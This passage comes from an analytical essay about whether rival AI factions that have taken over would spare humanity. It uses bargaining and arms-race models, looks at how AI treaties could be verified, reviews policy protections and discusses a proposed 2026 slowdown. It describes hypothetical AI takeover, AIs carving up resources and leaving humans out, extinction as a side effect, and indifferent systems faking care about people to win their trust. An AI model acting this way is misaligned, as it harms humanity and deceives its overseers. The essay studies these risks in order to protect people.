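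Rivalry also makes delay matter far more. A single system that expects to last for billions of years loses almost nothing by waiting a month. But suppose two equal factions double their industry every year, and one loses a month by protecting people. Its rival would then be about 6% larger. If they later divided the solar system in proportion to their strength, the careful faction would get 48.6% instead of 50%. That loss is about 14 million times as large as a billionth. If industry doubled every month, the rival would be twice as large and the careful faction would get a third, or only a fifth if shares were proportional to the square of strength (a decisiveness of 2).

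Christiano thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, because going a few days faster gains the systems very little as a group but can greatly increase one system's share. *On Eating the Sun* similarly argues that AI systems acting together might avoid steps that are hard to reverse, while competing ones would have a strong incentive to turn the Sun into machines quickly.

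Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because a single AI system might quickly gain a decisive lead. Sparing Earth would then once again require little sacrifice, and people's survival would depend on whether the winner cared about them at all. Peace between the factions would not necessarily help people. One reader of Soares's essay pointed out that AI systems could agree to divide up the universe and leave people out of the negotiations. Another compared the AI systems to European colonial powers, which often fought each other but still conquered other peoples.

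### Could one caring faction protect everyone?

Suppose there are five equal factions, and only one cares about people. If together they have only as much energy as the world uses today, each has 4 trillion watts, half of what it would take to feed everyone in shelters. If they have 25 times as much, each has 100 trillion watts, and the caring faction could feed everyone with 8% of its energy. The other factions would use none of their energy for this, so the caring faction would fall behind. When decisiveness is high, even a gap this small can grow until the weaker side has almost nothing.

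Leaving people's farms alone would take fewer resources than building shelters, but the caring faction could do that only on its own territory. It couldn't keep the other factions' waste heat and carbon dioxide out of its air. If four of the five factions expanded as fast as they could, the crops would fail only slightly later than if all five did. The caring faction would have to stop the others by force or offer them something in exchange for slowing down, and early in the race it would have little to offer.

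If one AI faction cared about people, its rivals could also use them as hostages. A rival indifferent to people would normally have no reason to bomb a shelter, but it might threaten to do so if that made the caring faction give up a mine.

Earth would become much easier to protect if it lasted until AI factions could capture far more of the Sun's output. A faction with 1% of that output could fully compensate the others for Earth's sunlight by giving up about one part in 20 million of its energy. It might not need to, since nobody would gain much by attacking a well-defended planet for half a billionth of the Sun's light. A faction that cared about people would therefore have to keep them alive through the early years, when it was weakest and had the most to lose by helping them.

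### Earth left alone, people kept alive, or nobody left

To leave Earth alone, the factions would have to accept the largest sacrifice in the table and limit the heat and pollution they produced. Slight concern for people might be enough if a single system ruled or if all the factions had agreed to hold back. In an open race, most of the powerful factions would probably need to care strongly about people or have good reason to fear the consequences of harming them.

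Keeping people alive in a shelter would take far fewer resources than leaving them Earth and its sunlight. Greenblatt expects that a system with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter. Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take even fewer resources, but Greenblatt counts this as death unless they would agree to it. People in a shelter would have food but no land, and the faction that ran it would decide how many to keep. A system that cared only about humanity's survival could keep just a few thousand.

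The third outcome is human extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes extinction as an unintended side effect of industrial progress among the ways AI could kill everyone. This could happen even if some factions cared slightly about people. Shelters for eight billion people would take time to build, and a faction that cared slightly might not start until it had the resources to spare, by which time the harvests might already have failed.

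## What could protect people's share while the race goes on?

Protection would matter most early in a race, when sparing farmland would take the largest share of each faction's resources. The obvious remedy is for the rivals to stop competing, and they would usually have good reason to make a deal. If two factions were equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of everything, each would get 40% on average by fighting, compared with 50% by splitting everything peacefully.

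### Why a truce can leave the weapons in place

A settlement prevents the damage of war, but rivals who divide the prize according to their chances of winning still arm as heavily as they would for a war. Other ways of dividing it can lead them to arm less.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider a rule that gives each side what it could expect from a war and splits equally whatever peace saves. Part of each side's share then doesn't depend on its weapons. If φ is the fraction of output that would survive a war, each of two identical rivals spends this fraction of its resources on arms:

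g/R = φm/(φm + 1)

When decisiveness (m) is 1, the share of resources used for arming falls from a half to a third if war would destroy half of everything, and to a sixth if war would destroy four-fifths.

A truce may also fail because both sides must keep arming to maintain it. War destroys part of the prize, but the winner may no longer have a rival to arm against. In a two-period model by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, a war in the first period eliminates the loser. If m is 1 and two equal rivals value the future as much as the present, both prefer war whenever it would destroy less than a fifth of the prize.

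In a 1953 letter quoted in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He thought deterrence would work, but doubted that the country could afford it forever.

### Why rivals may not trust a deal

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main reasons why rational rivals can fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war. The first is that each has secrets and a motive to bluff. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct this mistake because the Russians would have dismissed its claims as boasting, and explaining its plans would have helped them prepare.

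The second reason is a commitment problem, meaning a rival can't bind itself to keep a promise it will later want to break. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot.

Suppose each of two factions would win 60% of the time if it struck first, and war would cause each side losses worth 5% of the prize. Each needs at least 55% of the prize to prefer peace, and they can't both have that much. If each side's losses were worth 15%, each would settle for 45%, so a deal could last. Strong defences also help, because they reduce what either side can gain by attacking. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes a war by itself, but thinks it makes other disputes harder to settle.

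Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause the same trouble. Suppose m is 1 and two equally armed factions know that one of them will soon have twice the arms of the other. The growing faction's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 67%. If both factions are patient, the other faction does better to attack now unless a war would destroy at least a seventh of what they are fighting over. The growing faction would be willing to promise not to use its new strength, but it would later have good reason to break that promise. If industry doubled every month, a one-month head start would create this problem.

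States could fight a pre-emptive war over AI before any AI faction exists. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to countries racing to build superintelligence and finds a significant risk of such a war before one of them succeeds.

### When rivals can do without weapons

About 26 of the world's 196 countries have no army, including Costa Rica and Iceland, though seven have a treaty with a country that protects them. *Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2021) examines when two rivals could both stay unarmed without outside protection.

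In their model, a rival that secretly builds one gun can seize all of its unarmed neighbour's unsecured output. Suppose each produces 100 units and half of that is secure. The attacker keeps its own 100 and takes 50, for a total of 150. If the war destroys a third of everything, the attacker is left with 100, the same as if it had not attacked.

The table gives the smallest share of output that a war would have to destroy for unarmed peace to last, assuming the war would damage secure and insecure output equally.

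| Share of output that is secure | Two equal rivals | One rival twice as rich as the other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 67% |
| Half | 33% | 50% |
| 90% | 9% | 17% |

The poorer rival is harder to keep at peace because it has less to lose in a war and more to take. The richer one can help by giving it some resources, but at best this makes the two equal. If war destroys nothing, unarmed peace is impossible, however secure or equal the rivals are.

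In the model, attacking an unarmed neighbour destroys as much as a war between two armies, which seems unlikely. Factions might make this true by preparing to wreck their own mines and power stations if anyone invaded.

Disarmament alone might not protect people's food, because a faction that stopped building missiles could use the metal for more solar panels and put them on farmland. To do so, a treaty would also have to limit the land that factions used and the heat and pollution they produced.

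### Could AI systems check each other's promises?

People sometimes keep agreements without an outside authority to enforce them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who were in danger of overfishing their waters in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each day everyone moved along one spot. The fishers enforced the system themselves, and a boat in the wrong place would have been easy to notice.

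AI systems might make much more ambitious agreements. Some writers expect them to show each other their code, or to change themselves so that they have to keep a promise. Rivals could also build "treaty bots" together to enforce an agreement even if one of the rivals later changed its mind. If all this worked, several factions might behave almost like one.

Assadi isn't convinced. If future AI systems resemble today's, reading their code may reveal little more about what they will do than a brain scan reveals about what a person will do. Jointly built machines could also contain hidden tricks. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write harmless-looking software for nuclear inspectors that would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with a tiny amount of nuclear material as a real warhead, which would have let a country dismantle fakes,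 get credit for them and keep its weapons.

A stricter programming language might have prevented that trick, but the two sides could still misunderstand what they had agreed the program should do. A faction would also need to know that the code it had inspected was the code its rival was running.

I think promises about land would be easier to check than promises about intentions. Satellite images can show solar panels on a wheat field, but a faction could hide a copy of itself in a basement. An agreement to leave farmland alone might therefore be more practical than an agreement to stop competing.

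### A share that only people can own

Korinek's 2018 talk on machines competing with people for scarce resources lists three ways to protect people. The first is a guaranteed subsistence income. A fixed sum of money would be risky because food prices could rise beyond it, as rice prices did in Bengal. The income would have to rise with food prices, or people could receive the food directly. Better technology could reduce the resources needed to provide subsistence.

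Korinek's second option is to reserve some property for people. For example, the law could allow only people, not machines, to own certain fields. But a faction could pay somebody to own a field on its behalf, and smoke from its factories could still ruin crops on the reserved fields.

The third option is to steer technological progress. A government might support solar panels that float on the ocean, or ways to grow more food on less land. Steering is easiest when the safer technology is also cheaper. When it is slower or more expensive, each faction has a reason to avoid it and leave its rivals to use it.

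Korinek doesn't say who would enforce these policies. A government could enforce them while it still controlled taxes, courts and soldiers. After that, people would need the factions to enforce them. The factions might do so for selfish reasons, since a faction that seized people's land would become stronger, which would give its rivals reason to object.

Belgium's history shows that such an arrangement can work for a long time and then fail. In 1839 the great powers promised to respect Belgium's neutrality, partly because none of them wanted a rival to control it. The promise held until 1914, when Germany marched through Belgium to reach France quickly. Britain went to war over the invasion, but most of Belgium remained under occupation for four years.

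### One ruler or strong defences

Competition can produce what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, a world that hardly anyone would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land. When the two groups fought over territory, the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Most hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming.

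Assadi thinks three things could prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between rivals, or a strong advantage for defenders. If there is a 50% chance of lacking the first, a 50% chance of lacking the second when the first is missing, and a 50% chance of lacking the third when both are missing, then the chance of lacking all three is one in eight. Assadi doesn't give a personal estimate, but argues that ruling this future out would be a serious mistake.

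A world government could ban factions from building on farmland and punish any that did. It might form if countries gradually gave up powers to it, or if one country or AI system conquered the rest. But the hope of conquering the others could make the race fiercer, and a winner that didn't care about people would still have other reasons to take their land after the competition ended.

Even a human world government could be extremely dangerous. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who points out that the rulers of a global tyranny could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Their subjects would have no free country to escape to or learn from. Such a government might last much longer than past tyrannies, all of which had neighbours.

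Strong defences would let people live as they liked without keeping up with everyone else. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands still live much as their ancestors did, partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them until fairly recently. A weak state can also deter a much stronger one. North Korea has an economy about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it also has nuclear weapons and a huge amount of artillery that could shell Seoul.

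This would protect people only if they had weapons that still worked against AI factions and that the factions couldn't take over. Those weapons wouldn't lower food prices, and they couldn't stop waste heat from crossing the border unless people were willing to threaten war over the climate.

### Would a faction that cared about people fall behind?

Feeding people would take resources away from the race. Assadi mentions a possible answer, which is to race first and spend on other aims later, as Shulman's patient colonists do. That could work for aims that can be delayed, such as building art galleries, but people need food while the race goes on.

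Assadi doesn't estimate how far a caring faction would fall behind. A simple calculation suggests that the gap depends on whether the faction gives people a fixed amount or a fixed share of its output. Suppose two factions start equal and reinvest everything except what one of them gives to people. If people need a fixed amount of food, the caring faction soon grows almost as fast as its rival, because food takes up a shrinking share of its output. If it gives people a fixed share of its output, it keeps falling further behind.

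The table shows the caring faction's size as a percentage of its rival's.

| Share of output spent on people at the start | Long-run size if the amount stays fixed | Size after the rival has doubled ten times if the share stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 71% |
| 20% | 80% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |

A faction that began by spending 5% of its output on people could therefore feed them throughout the race and end up only 5% smaller. If the factions then divided a prize in proportion to their strength, it would get 48.7% instead of 50%. Allies or good defences might make up for this modest disadvantage. However, if m is well above 1, even a gap this small could keep growing.

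The burden of feeding people is heaviest at the start, so it would be much safer if several factions shared it, or if people kept their own farms and fed themselves.

A faction that left farms alone would also lose only a limited share of the land where it could put solar panels. Crops cover about an eighth of the world's ice-free land, so sparing all the cropland in its territory would typically rule out about an eighth of that land. The share would be higher in a fertile country such as Germany and much lower in a desert.

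AI systems that cared about people could even have an advantage at first. While people still owned the mines and power stations, they would have good reason to entrust them to systems that seemed to care about people. But an indifferent system would have just as much reason to pretend to care, so the advantage would depend on people being able to tell which systems really did.

### Slowing down before AI factions exist

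All these protections would be easier to set up while governments and companies still control the most powerful AI systems. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September and set out principles for legislation in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes required risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, considers this "speed limit" the essay's most novel idea and says Anthropic already follows a 14-day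 version.

The proposals face several objections. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should regulate itself, especially when Amodei's company is ahead. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, also wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the November plan was received coldly outside Anthropic.

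These critics mostly object to who would write the rules, which has little bearing on whether a slowdown would work. A more basic problem is that an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. If only one country waited, its rival could catch up or move ahead, and fear of that could lead the waiting country to stop early.

Waiting 60 to 90 days also wouldn't save any farmland by itself, but it would help if people used the time to find out whether their AI systems cared about them, or to agree on land that no machine could take. An international slowdown would require each country to check on the others, just as a treaty between AI factions would. For now, though, human inspectors could walk into a data centre, count the chips and switch them off.
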